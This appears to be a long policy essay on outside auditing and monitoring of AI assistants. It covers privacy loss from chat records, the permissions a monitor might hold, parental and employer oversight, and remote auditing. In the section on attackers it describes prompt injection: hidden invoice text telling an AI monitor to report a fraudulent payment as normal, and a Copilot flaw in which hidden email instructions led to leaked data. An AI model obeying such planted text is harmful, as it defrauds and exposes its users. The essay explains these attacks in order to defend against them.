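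Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord, promising to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise with a thorough investigation, and another with a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. Avani Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the gap she describes is real. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

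The table shows which harms each measure reaches.

| Measure | Outside check | Harms it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure of any outside assessment | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Published plans and incident reports | Severe harm on a similar scale |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits of the largest developers | Mainly severe risks from the most capable models |
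| California SB 813, early version | Voluntary certification | Injury and damage, including ordinary cases |
| California AB 1405, 2025 version | Rules for auditors | Whatever the audit covers |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Examination by the Commission or its experts | Breaches of the model rules; large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society |
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Mainly dangerous abilities and systems that disregard human intentions |

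These measures mostly don't cover everyday faults. Misunderstanding a shopper's dialect or giving one person harmful medical advice falls below a threshold of 50 deaths. European law could cover such faults if they were widespread enough, but its rules on general-purpose models don't give individual users a right to an audit of their own assistants. An audit that tested only whether the model could help someone build a weapon would be no use to the voter who suspects that her assistant relies on a single newspaper.

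Laws can require audits of ordinary harms, as New York City's did in 2021 for AI hiring tools. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that badly designed systems of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the people who use their products. Desai describes a new commercial service that combines a standard audit of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every three months. Businesses can demand a certificate from such a service before they buy, but a consumer who downloads a free app has no comparable bargaining power.

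## What privacy is lost when someone else can read an assistant's records?

Some of the best evidence about assistants comes from real conversations, which users started to get help, not to inform researchers. Anyone who reads them may learn about a user's health, money or politics, and about other people the user mentioned.

### What the records contain

People tell assistants things they would tell few other services. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of everyday ChatGPT use that included drafting an intimate letter to a partner, asking about one's immigration status and developing a private trading strategy. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, point out that a news site can record what someone reads, while a chatbot can record what she is trying to find out, often along with personal background. The voter's question about Senate candidates reveals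 her state, and also her illness if she adds that she can't afford her insulin.

Long conversations accumulate such details. An uploaded file can add many more, because a user who wants one clause of a contract explained usually uploads the whole contract. Many services offer file uploads and chat history only to people with an account, which ties the record to a name or an email address. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next. In Jarin and colleagues' study, ChatGPT kept most of what the invented users mentioned in passing, so someone who obtained only the memory notes could learn a good deal about months of use.

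The records also describe people who never agreed to let others read about them. A woman who asks an assistant how to support her depressed brother discloses his illness. Her consent to a study doesn't cover him, and he will probably never know that a stranger has read about him.

### Extensions that copied whole conversations

The security firm Koi searched for browser extensions that could read AI chats and found Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with more than six million users on Chrome. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of seven other AI services, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script replaced the browser's functions for sending and receiving data with its own, so every prompt and reply passed through it. The extension then sent the text to its publisher's servers, along with the time and a conversation identifier. It did this even when the VPN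 was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

The copying began with an update on 9 July 2025. Browsers install such updates automatically, so people who already had the extension never saw the new consent notice. Koi found the same code in seven more listings from the publisher, including an ad blocker, and counted over 8 million users in total. That figure counts installations, so someone with two browsers may appear twice, and some users may never have opened a chatbot.

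Koi's analysis of the code is good evidence that the extensions copied the chats. Its claim that the publisher sold them rests on the privacy policy, which says the company discloses prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". The policy also says that an affiliated data broker, BiScience, turns raw browsing data into "insights" for commercial use. The publisher therefore seems to have profited from the chats, but the policy doesn't establish whether buyers received full conversations or only statistics. The extension's page in Chrome's store, however, said that the publisher did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it benefits from alarm about them, but other researchers can check its account of the code.

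To record chats, a research extension needs permission to read the pages on which they appear, much as an abusive extension does. A user therefore can't tell from the browser's warning which kind she is installing. She has to check the extension's purpose, how it obtains consent and how it stores her chats. A careful research tool names the study, lets her read and delete each chat before it leaves her computer, and sends the rest to a named institution that will erase them by a stated date. Even then, a later update could widen what the tool collects, or somebody could buy or hack it. Donating an exported file avoids those risks, because the researchers receive the data once and have no continuing access to her browser.

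### Browser assistants and trackers

Other products send out private text as part of their normal operation, including browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions about the page a user has open. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria and colleagues (2025) examined nine of these assistants, including Monica, Sider, Merlin and Microsoft's Copilot. They recorded the traffic leaving the browser and used prompts to test whether an assistant had formed a profile of the user.

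Most of the assistants relied on their makers' servers instead of a model on the user's computer, and they could start without the user asking. They often sent the full content of the page, and sometimes whatever the user had typed into a form. Some also passed prompts and identifiers to outside trackers such as Google Analytics. A user who installs such an assistant to summarise news articles may therefore also be sharing her medical results or tax form.

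Ordinary chatbot websites share data too. Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts with 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and searched the traffic for the prompt, the account details and the address of the conversation. Seventeen services shared information with at least one other company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which lets a website's owner replay a visitor's session. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Seven of the services offered private modes, and when the researchers repeated the test in those modes, they found no conversation content or identity going to outside companies. They used one short prompt in one browser, so they could have missed sharing in mobile apps, in longer chats or directly between companies' servers.

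Another report on trackers, LeakyLM from the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, warns that trackers in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity leak users' conversations. In most cases, the trackers received the conversation's web address, which lets an outsider read the chat only if the service doesn't check who is asking. Grok left conversations open by default to anyone with the address, and Perplexity did so for people who hadn't logged in. LeakyLM states that it has no evidence of trackers reading any conversation.

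For these reasons, ndurner's critical blog post, *LeakyLM*, argues that only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have exposed the content of chats. ChatGPT and Claude shared more limited data, such as addresses, chat titles, cookies and email addresses. This reading fits the evidence better than the report's headline claim, but the remaining exposure can still be serious. The LeakyLM report found that ChatGPT sent chat titles from free accounts to Google Analytics, and a title that mentions pregnancy reveals a lot even without the chat. It also found that Claude sent users' email addresses to Intercom, a customer-support service, even if they never opened the support window. Jazlan and colleagues independently observed the same thing.

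The two studies report conflicting results on private modes. LeakyLM reports that the sharing happened whether or not people used them. The teams may have tested different settings. Until someone explains the conflict, using a private mode is a sensible precaution, but it may not prevent the sharing.

### The order for 20 million conversations

Records that a company keeps for its own purposes can reach readers whom neither the company nor its users chose. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers and authors have also sued. To learn how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, the news organisations asked for a sample of 120 million user conversations. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with names and similar details removed, but kept the right to ask for more.

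In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. The court ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that the judges considered sufficient: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of stored chats, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. The second judge also noted that users had given their data to OpenAI voluntarily, but this does not apply to the people they wrote about.

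OpenAI objected that almost all the conversations were irrelevant to the case. It said that, by the news organisations' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of the chats were specifically relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The judges answered that the other chats could help show whether OpenAI's copying counted as fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Another objection to OpenAI's plan, raised in National Law Review, is that a company that runs the search itself controls the index and the matching rules, so the other side can't check whether anything is missing. An auditor who accepts search results instead of records can't check this either.

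Only the other side's lawyers and experts were to read the chats, but the users had no chance to object. According to OpenAI, the same court had refused to make The New York Times hand over its staff's chats with OpenAI's models. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026.

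Courts can also make chats public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports a ruling of 3 December on conversations between ChatGPT and Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The people suing OpenAI accuse it of closing her account without warning the police. OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations sealed, but the judge ordered most of the material made public, except for instructions for making weapons and one name. The public has a strong reason to know how ChatGPT answered her, but the ruling also shows that a user's chats can become public after she dies.

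### Why removing names is not enough

In an invented conversation, a user writes that she is a vet who moved from Portugal to join a country practice, that her twins start school in September, and that she has been drinking at work. The assistant suggests confiding in a colleague. She replies that the only other vet there is her brother-in-law, who is hiding debts from her sister. The conversation contains no names, addresses or phone numbers, so software that removes only those would leave it unchanged.

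Suppose an assistant's records don't name a user but show that she is a vet from Portugal whose twins are starting school. Her neighbours would recognise her at once, and a stranger who knew only her county could probably find her too. If the county has 400,000 adults and one in 4,000 is a vet, it has 100 vets. If one vet in 20 came from Portugal, one in 50 has twins starting school, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit is 100 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.1. Since one such person exists, she is very likely the only one. Anyone reading the records also learns about her brother-in-law's debts if she mentioned them to the assistant.

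Search records can reveal who a person is even after the person's name is removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at The New York Times identified one user, Thelma Arnold of Lilburn, Georgia, from her searches.

A conversation can also be private without identifying anyone. For example, a trading strategy is valuable to a competitor who doesn't know who wrote it. OpenAI told the court that its software was not designed to remove private information that didn't identify the user.

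Removing more text can make the records useless. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) says that OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. The judge called the data "unusable", and OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January. The memorandum also accuses OpenAI of deleting billions of chats and hiding its ability to search them. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies violating the court's preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities.

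Researchers often need the details that identify a person. In the health study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, some risks became visible only when the judging model was given more information about the user, and redaction can remove that information.

### What users know and what they agree to share

Even a careful user would struggle to find out who receives her data. Jazlan and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 20 chatbots. Every policy disclosed some collection for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight described the recipients only in general terms. The policies of the three services that sent readable chats to Microsoft Clarity named some recipients but not Clarity. The policies of Claude and OpenRouter were more informative and gave a broad list of the companies involved.

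Users also misunderstand how the products work. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users in a 2024 study and found that mistaken ideas about the technology limited the users' awareness of the risks, though the sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of chats (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

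In the donation studies described earlier, many people agreed to donate their data when researchers asked openly, but far fewer followed through. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have found the export tedious. These studies involved researchers who asked for permission, so they don't show how many users would let an auditor hired by the company read their chats. The polls that found large majorities for independent testing didn't include that question.

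### If only the company can read them

Supporters of outside access can reply that the provider already holds all these records, so the chats aren't private even if everyone else is refused. The company is then the only party able to study them, and it can choose which failures to report. Privacy is also a convenient argument for a company with something to hide. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a similar point about OpenAI's resistance to the log order. He argued that a company that truly valued privacy would not gather so much data, and that companies should delete data they no longer need.

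The reply is a persuasive argument against letting only the company read the records. It doesn't justify handing over whole archives, because each new reader adds a copy that someone can steal, subpoena or misuse. New readers may also be more interested in who wrote a chat. An engineer looking for a bug has little reason to care, but a journalist, a rival company or an abusive former partner might. Companies sometimes have good reasons to limit even their own staff's access. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its engineers when they were tracing the faults of 2025, but also protected users from having their chats casually read.

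The privacy risk depends on the form of access. An outsider who receives 500 chats from people who agreed to join a study of health advice adds much less risk than one who receives 20 million chats from people who were never asked.

### Four ways to expose less

| Measure | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Conversations outside the sample | Everything in the sampled ones | Rare failures |
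| Redaction on the user's device | Names and details removed before anyone else receives the copy | Details the software and the user miss | Context needed to judge an answer |
| Short retention | Old chats, against theft and later demands | Recent chats, and copies already shared | Evidence of slow changes and past faults |
| Consent for each use | The user's choice of reader and purpose | Other people in the chat | People who refuse, who may differ from those who agree |

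A random sample of chats is much more likely to include something from a frequent user than to include any particular chat. If a company draws 20 million chats at random from 20 billion, each chat has a one in 1,000 chance of selection, but a user with 500 stored chats has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one selected. Sampling users instead of chats would expose fewer people but reveal more about each of them. Studies of an assistant's memory need those longer histories.

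Most monitors need only small samples, because a few thousand conversations without a failure rule out all but low failure rates. The news organisations needed far more because they were looking for rare conversations. At the estimated rates, a random sample of 3,000 would probably have contained none. To find rare events, a monitor needs either a very large sample or a search whose rules she can inspect.

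When records are redacted on the user's device instead of by the company, she can read the result before she sends it, and the company can't quietly remove evidence against itself. Software will still miss clues like the vet's twins, so the user has to look for those herself, which takes time and may discourage her from donating.

Short retention is the only one of the four that also reduces what the company can read. However, it can conflict with accountability. Ben Vanik had lost most of his January logs when he tried to prove that Claude Code had become worse. A provider could partly resolve this conflict by deleting its own copies early while letting users keep full copies. Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 the judge in the copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, so users could no longer assume that a chat they deleted would disappear.

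Requiring consent for each use would have stopped the Urban VPN update, because the publisher would have had to ask again before copying chats. Consent works best when the request states who will read the chats, what question they want to answer and when they will delete the chats. The voter might agree to share this month's election chats with a university but refuse to share last year's medical ones. She could then remove her friends' names and stories on her own phone before sending anything, which would give them some protection even though nobody has asked for their consent. If she does not want anyone to read the chats, some of the cryptographic and hardware methods described in a later section can run a test on them and release only the result.

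## What power does an outside monitor gain over a personal assistant?

Some assistants can now read a person's email, calendar and files and make payments. An assistant with all of this access can find an electricity bill in its user's inbox, compare it with last month's and pay it. An outside monitor that checks the assistant for mistakes may need some of the same access, which gives the monitor, or a thief who steals its login, some power over the user.

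Many people are reluctant to give even the assistant this much access. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 US ChatGPT users how willing they would be to let chatbots access their email in exchange for more personalised answers. The average was 16.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised it only to 24.7.

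### Six permissions

Programs usually connect to an email or calendar account with a token, a credential that lets them use the account without the password. Each token has a scope, which lists what the program may do, such as read or send messages. The table ranks six permissions by the worst damage each is likely to allow on its own.

| Permission | What the monitor could detect or prevent | What the monitor or an intruder could do |
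|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive summaries | Unusual totals, such as a jump in payments | Learn her habits, such as when she is away |
| 2. Read past logs | Mistakes, leaks and repeated bias, after the event | Copy her letters, blackmail her, write convincing fraud messages |
| 3. Watch live | A theft or a crisis while it is happening | Read login codes before they expire, follow her movements |
| 4. Send test requests | Faults that ordinary use rarely reveals | Have the assistant fetch private files or make a payment |
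| 5. Approve or pause actions | A mistaken payment, before the money leaves | Block her rent, or let a fraudulent payment through |
| 6. Change settings | Future harm, by removing a risky tool or lowering a spending limit | Switch off safeguards, change what the assistant recommends, add permissions |

Summaries expose the least information, but the monitor has to trust whoever writes them. If the assistant summarises its own work, it may leave out a payment it got wrong. A simple program on the voter's device could count payments from the log instead, though it would miss any problem it wasn't programmed to count.

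Live access is more dangerous than access to old records because many services confirm a new password by emailing a code that expires within minutes. Even a monitor that can only read the voter's email could let a thief take over her bank account by requesting a password reset and copying the code before it expires.

Test requests rank fourth only if they run in the voter's own account, where a request to summarise her bank statements gets a real answer and a test payment moves real money. The same tests are safer than reading her logs if they run in a separate account with invented emails and no bank card. But the assistant may behave differently there because that account won't contain her memory notes.

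A monitor that approves actions can stop harm, but someone has to decide whether the assistant should wait or go ahead when the monitor doesn't respond. If it waits, a fault in the monitor's systems can keep the voter from paying her rent, but if it goes ahead, an attacker can avoid review by disabling the monitor. The voter could reduce both problems by requiring approval only for large payments and new recipients. Control of the settings ranks last because whoever has it may be able to grant themselves the other five permissions.

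### New ways for attackers to get in

A monitor's credentials give attackers another route into the user's accounts. In 2026, attackers used such a connection against the software company Vercel. According to Trend Micro, a security company, malware infected Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool, around February. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Context.ai blocked an intruder in March, but that the intruder had probably also obtained some users' tokens. One of those users worked at Vercel and, according to Context.ai, had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions.

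According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords and keys for other services. The attacker decrypted the ones that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel says that this affected a limited number of customers, but that the compromise of Context.ai's tool may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations.

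A monitor with a token as broad as Context.ai's would have given the attacker the same way in, however honest its staff were, although Context.ai wasn't monitoring Vercel and Vercel wasn't its customer. A strong password might not have protected the employee, since a program with a valid token doesn't need a password.

If a monitor keeps copies of chats, it creates a second set of records that can be stolen or leaked. Tran and colleagues mention that the chatbot provider WotNot accidentally exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs in 2024 through an unprotected cloud system. In April 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that WorkComposer, which sells software for monitoring employees, had also left more than 21 million screenshots of workers' computers open to anyone on the internet. Even if the voter deletes a chat from her assistant, the monitor's copy could still be exposed in a breach.

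The third danger is prompt injection, which arises when the monitor is an AI system. Prompt injection is text in a document or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a fraudster could send the voter an invoice containing an instruction in white type to report the payment as normal. The voter wouldn't see it, but an AI monitor reading the invoice would. Language models receive their instructions and the material they are examining as one stream of text, and developers haven't found a dependable way to make them follow only the instructions.

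In June 2025 the firm Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

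The damage from an injection depends on the monitor's permissions. A successful injection produces a false report if the monitor can only write reports, but it may get the attacker money if the monitor can approve payments. The invoice could also deceive both the assistant and the monitor, particularly if they run on the same model. A monitor that checks only the amount, recipient and date, without reading the invoice, is much harder to deceive this way, but it will miss any fault that appears only in the text.

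### Limiting the monitor

Read-only access prevents a monitor from sending messages, making payments or changing settings. Enkrypt AI, for example, sells a tool for checking workplace use of ChatGPT and tells customers to connect it with a read-only key. A read-only monitor can still copy what it reads, so the voter should also limit what it can see. A monitor that checks payments may need the amounts and recipients from the past month but none of her email.

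Expiry and revocation limit how long a token works. A thief has 98% less time to use a token that lasts a week than one that lasts a year. The voter can also revoke it sooner, for example on the day she hears of a breach. Neither measure recovers what somebody has already copied, and an attacker who controls the monitor's systems during that week can do all the harm the token's scope allows.

The voter also needs a record of what the monitor does. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 245 people in South Korea who shared chatbot accounts, and interviews with 36 sharers. Most shared with family, friends or colleagues, and the most common rule was to respect one another's privacy. Yet 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted reading other people's chats, and doing so often left no trace. The sample isn't representative, but it shows how easily people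 who know and trust each other break a rule when nobody can see them do it. The paper also cites earlier research by Birnholtz and others, in which participants spied less on the person they were paired with if that person could see them checking.

A useful record would show the voter who opened which items, when, and what they changed. The provider or her own device should keep it, because an intruder who takes over the monitor could erase a record stored there. OpenAI logs every authenticated request that employers make through its compliance service, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. It keeps these logs for security and compliance, not to tell workers who has read their chats.

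Companies can divide permissions among people too. In ChatGPT's business version, only a workspace owner can create a key that reads conversations, while an ordinary administrator can give access to narrower records, such as logins. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account therefore gets less than one who takes over an owner's. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) similarly recommends precautions such as vetting evaluators of AI systems, then monitoring and limiting their access.

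### A monitor the user chooses

Technical limits matter less if the user can't refuse or remove the monitor. ChatGPT offers three arrangements that give the user very different amounts of control.

| Monitor | What the monitor sees | What it can change | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | A short notice about a possible suicide risk | Nothing | The user or the contact |
| Parent | Alerts about self-harm or a ban for violence; the teenager's settings | Features, memory, hours of use | The parent or the teenager |
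| Employer | Prompts, files, replies and history, where enabled | Features, retention, access; can delete the account | The employer |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced the first of these. An adult user nominates one person, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects a possible suicide risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff may then read the conversation. If they find the risk serious, they send the contact a brief notice. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that the notice gives only the general reason and never includes the chat.

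The contact therefore receives even less information than the summaries at the top of the ranking provide, but may still be able to help. The user also decides in advance, when she can think calmly, who should hear about a crisis. But the contact receives only one result of OpenAI's monitoring and can't check whether OpenAI noticed the right conversations or judged them well.

### Parents

OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025. Parents can turn off voice, memory and image generation and set hours when ChatGPT won't work, but they can't read conversations. They have the last permission in the ranking but not the second or third. A teenager can't change these settings while the accounts are linked. Either side can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice if the teenager does.

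Even this control can be narrower than a parent expects. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can stop code run by ChatGPT Work, the version that carries out tasks, from connecting to online services. Search, plugins, connectors and the built-in browser have separate controls, so a parent who blocks only the code's connections hasn't taken the assistant offline.

Parents are responsible for their children and may be able to get help quickly in an emergency. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) concedes that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to accounts it bans for violent activity and said they aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

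Alerts can fail to be sent, or they can reach the wrong person. Bitdefender reports critics' concern that the teenagers most at risk may refuse to link their accounts. Nelson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* that she repeatedly typed explicit messages into a linked teenage account and OpenAI sent no alert. Her test was informal, and it appeared on the website of BrightCanary, which sells a competing product. An alert can also reach a parent who is causing the distress, and a teenager who fears that may stop asking for help.

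BrightCanary's alternative is a keyboard that scans everything the child types, in ChatGPT and elsewhere, and alerts parents in real time. It doesn't depend on OpenAI noticing a problem. But it would also scan messages to friends, and it doesn't capture the assistant's replies. It could flag a child's question about suicide but couldn't show the parent whether ChatGPT had given a dangerous answer. Live scanning is easier to justify for a short time after a specific danger than as a routine for years.

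### Employers

Employers can see much more than parents can. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* tells workers that their administrator may be able to read, export, keep and delete their prompts, uploaded files, replies and chat history. Since 2024, OpenAI has also included ChatGPT's memories in the records available to large employers.

A worker can lock a ChatGPT conversation with a PIN, but her employer's compliance tools can still read it. If she deletes a conversation, those tools can retrieve it for up to 30 days, according to Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs for 30 days, but employers can download them continuously and store them for as long as their own rules allow. New events usually appear in the logs within half an hour, so an employer can investigate a leak the same day but would see a payment too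 late to stop it.

Employers have good reasons to keep some of these records. A bank may have to show a regulator how its staff advised a customer, and a hospital may need to find out whether someone pasted a patient's file into a chat. The account is for work, and the employer is responsible for what workers do with it. But a worker may also ask the assistant about a medical appointment or a dispute with her manager, and she can't easily refuse monitoring that comes with the job.

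She can keep private questions in a personal account, which the employer's administrator normally doesn't control. She should open it with a private email address, since the employer can later take over management of an account tied to a work address by claiming the address's internet domain. Whether the employer gave notice of monitoring can also matter legally. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a worker whose employer had read his messages, partly because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the employer had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring.

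A fair arrangement would let the employer search for specific risks, such as customers' account numbers. Anyone who wanted to open a whole conversation would have to state a reason and get a second person's agreement. Workers could see a list of each time someone had opened theirs.

### Insurers and the state

An insurer that covers losses from an assistant's mistaken payments has a reason to check how the assistant makes payments. It might set a lower premium for customers who use spending limits, much as some car insurers give discounts to drivers who let them record their driving. But the insurer could also use the records to refuse a claim or raise the premium for someone whose calendar is full of hospital appointments. Customers who refuse monitoring would lose the discount, so consent means less when a customer has little money. To offer the discount, the insurer would need payment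 records and proof that the spending limit was on, but no access to the customer's email or calendar.

The state may be able to monitor without consent or a contract. It can investigate crimes, and a regulator can compare thousands of users to find a fault that no individual would notice. The user can't end this access by closing an account or changing jobs, so courts and legislatures have to set the limits. A regulator that wants to test an assistant can usually run its own accounts. If it needs to read a particular person's chats, it should have to justify that to someone independent, and the access should last only for a limited period.

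Tran and colleagues tested whether people judge these outsiders differently. Each participant rated 30 invented cases in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 out of 100, and the recipient made no detectable difference. Average ratings for a hospital and an insurance company probably differed by less than 3 points. Compared with asking for their consent, sharing the chats without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points, but telling them without asking made almost no difference.

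This suggests that people object to secrecy, though the effect is small compared with their general dislike of sharing. The invented cases didn't include parents or employers, and people may react more strongly to a real insurer with power over their premium than to one in a survey.

### What people stop saying

People sometimes change what they write when they know that someone may read their messages. In *I, Robot? (2025)*, an author who communicates by typing into a device that speaks aloud kept a diary while logging this speech for seven months. Within two weeks, the author was avoiding words, phrases and tones that had come naturally. A researcher writing for Tech Policy Press reports that some participants posted less often and expressed fewer emotions after they became aware that a study was monitoring their social media.

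People who share accounts also adjust their behaviour. Song and colleagues' respondents mentioned rules such as not asking overly private questions and deleting sensitive ones. Some preferred to share with strangers because they felt more self-conscious when a friend or relative might read their chats. An auditor the user doesn't know may therefore inhibit her less than her mother or manager would, even with the same access.

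State surveillance may have a similar effect. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after June 2013, when newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. His data couldn't show why particular readers stayed away.

None of this evidence measures how much people hold back from an AI assistant under different monitors. The diary describes one person, and interviews depend on what people remember and admit. Some evidence also suggests that worry doesn't always stop people. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

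Monitoring is meant to cause some self-censorship, as when a nurse stops pasting patients' names into a chat. This becomes harmful when she also stops asking about a drug dose because her question might look ignorant. The monitor's logs are then misleading, because they contain fewer of the conversations in which bad advice would matter most. An employer could check for this by comparing only the total number of health questions before and after announcing a new monitoring policy.

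### A consumer group checks for favouritism

Suppose the voter lets a consumer group find out whether her assistant favours companies that have commercial deals with its provider. NTIA points out that inputs and outputs may be enough to check for discrimination, so the group can start without access to her account or logs and request access only if the question requires it.

The group first has to define "favours". Counting recommendations proves little, because a partner with a cheaper product deserves more of them. The group could instead describe two travel insurance policies with equal prices and benefits, give one the partner's name and the other a rival's, and ask the assistant to choose. It would then swap the names and ask again. If the names make no difference, the assistant should choose the partner's policy about half the time.

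The partner might still win more often because it has a better reputation. To allow for this, the group can put the same questions to an assistant whose provider has no deal with either company. If the partner wins 60% of the time with the first assistant and 50% with the second, the group needs about 385 independent answers from each assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the earlier formula for comparing two percentages. The group can collect all of these answers through its own accounts, so it doesn't need the voter's permission to test the assistant in general.

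Her own assistant could behave differently because of its memory notes. To test that, she can disconnect her email, files and bank card, leave memory on, and paste in the questions herself, each in a new chat. She then sends the group only each question's number and the company the assistant chose. The group never holds a token, so a thief who breaks into its systems gets no access to her account.

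One person's answers can reveal only a strong bias. Over 50 questions, a fair assistant could easily choose the partner up to 32 times by chance. If many members each contribute ten answers, the group can detect a smaller bias across all of them. If each member's answers are correlated at 0.2, as in the earlier example of donated conversations, the group needs about 1,080 answers from 108 members, compared with 385 if all the answers were independent.

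The assistant might also behave differently when it spends real money. To check, the voter could use a program on her own device to list the assistant's past purchases, with the options it considered, their prices and its choice. Such a list is a summary, the first permission in the ranking. The list would be weaker evidence than the swapped names, because the partner may sometimes have been the best choice for her. It could still show whether the test questions had missed something.

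The higher permissions would add little. Full logs would reveal why she was travelling and with whom, which the group doesn't need to know. Live access would help only if the group had to act at once. The power to approve purchases would let the group prevent favouritism but not measure it better. Changing the settings could alter the behaviour the group was trying to test.

To also learn whether biased advice changes what people buy, the group would need a separate experiment with volunteers. *The Hidden Puppet Master (2026)* recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to talk to assistants with hidden aims. The harmful aims included commercial influence, and each was paired with a beneficial one for comparison. Volunteers can take part in such a study without giving anyone access to their own accounts.

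The group still has to know which companies are partners. It can collect public announcements, but it may miss a private deal and count that partner as an ordinary rival, which would hide some of the bias. Even full access to the voter's account would not reveal such deals, because the provider holds the contracts.

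## Can an assistant be checked without exposing private data or the model?

The consumer group could test for favouritism without access to the voter's account, because the assistant's answers were all the evidence it needed. But somebody has to examine users' conversations to find out how often users in general receive harmful advice, and somebody has to identify the model to confirm that the public gets the one an auditor tested. Several techniques let an outsider answer such questions without seeing the conversations or the weights. They differ in whom the outsider still has to trust, what resources they require and how close they are to everyday use.

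### Sending the question to the data

In remote auditing, the auditor sends a program to the company's records instead of receiving a copy of them. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how to do this with PySyft, the non-profit's free software. The company loads a log of conversations onto a server, along with a mock log that has the same format but invented contents. The auditor downloads the mock log and uses it to write and test her program, which might count harmful replies. She then submits the program to the company. If the company approves it, the program runs on the real log, and she receives the count without seeing the conversations.

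In the basic set-up, the auditor has to trust that the company loaded the genuine log. OpenMined describes more elaborate set-ups that would make it very difficult to substitute a different one. The company also controls which results are released. In OpenMined's worked example, the owner runs the program and looks at the result before releasing it, so it could hold back an embarrassing answer. An agreement could require the company to approve or reject each program before running it, and to publish a list of those it rejects. The company relies on its reviewers to notice a program that is described as counting replies but copies private text into the result.

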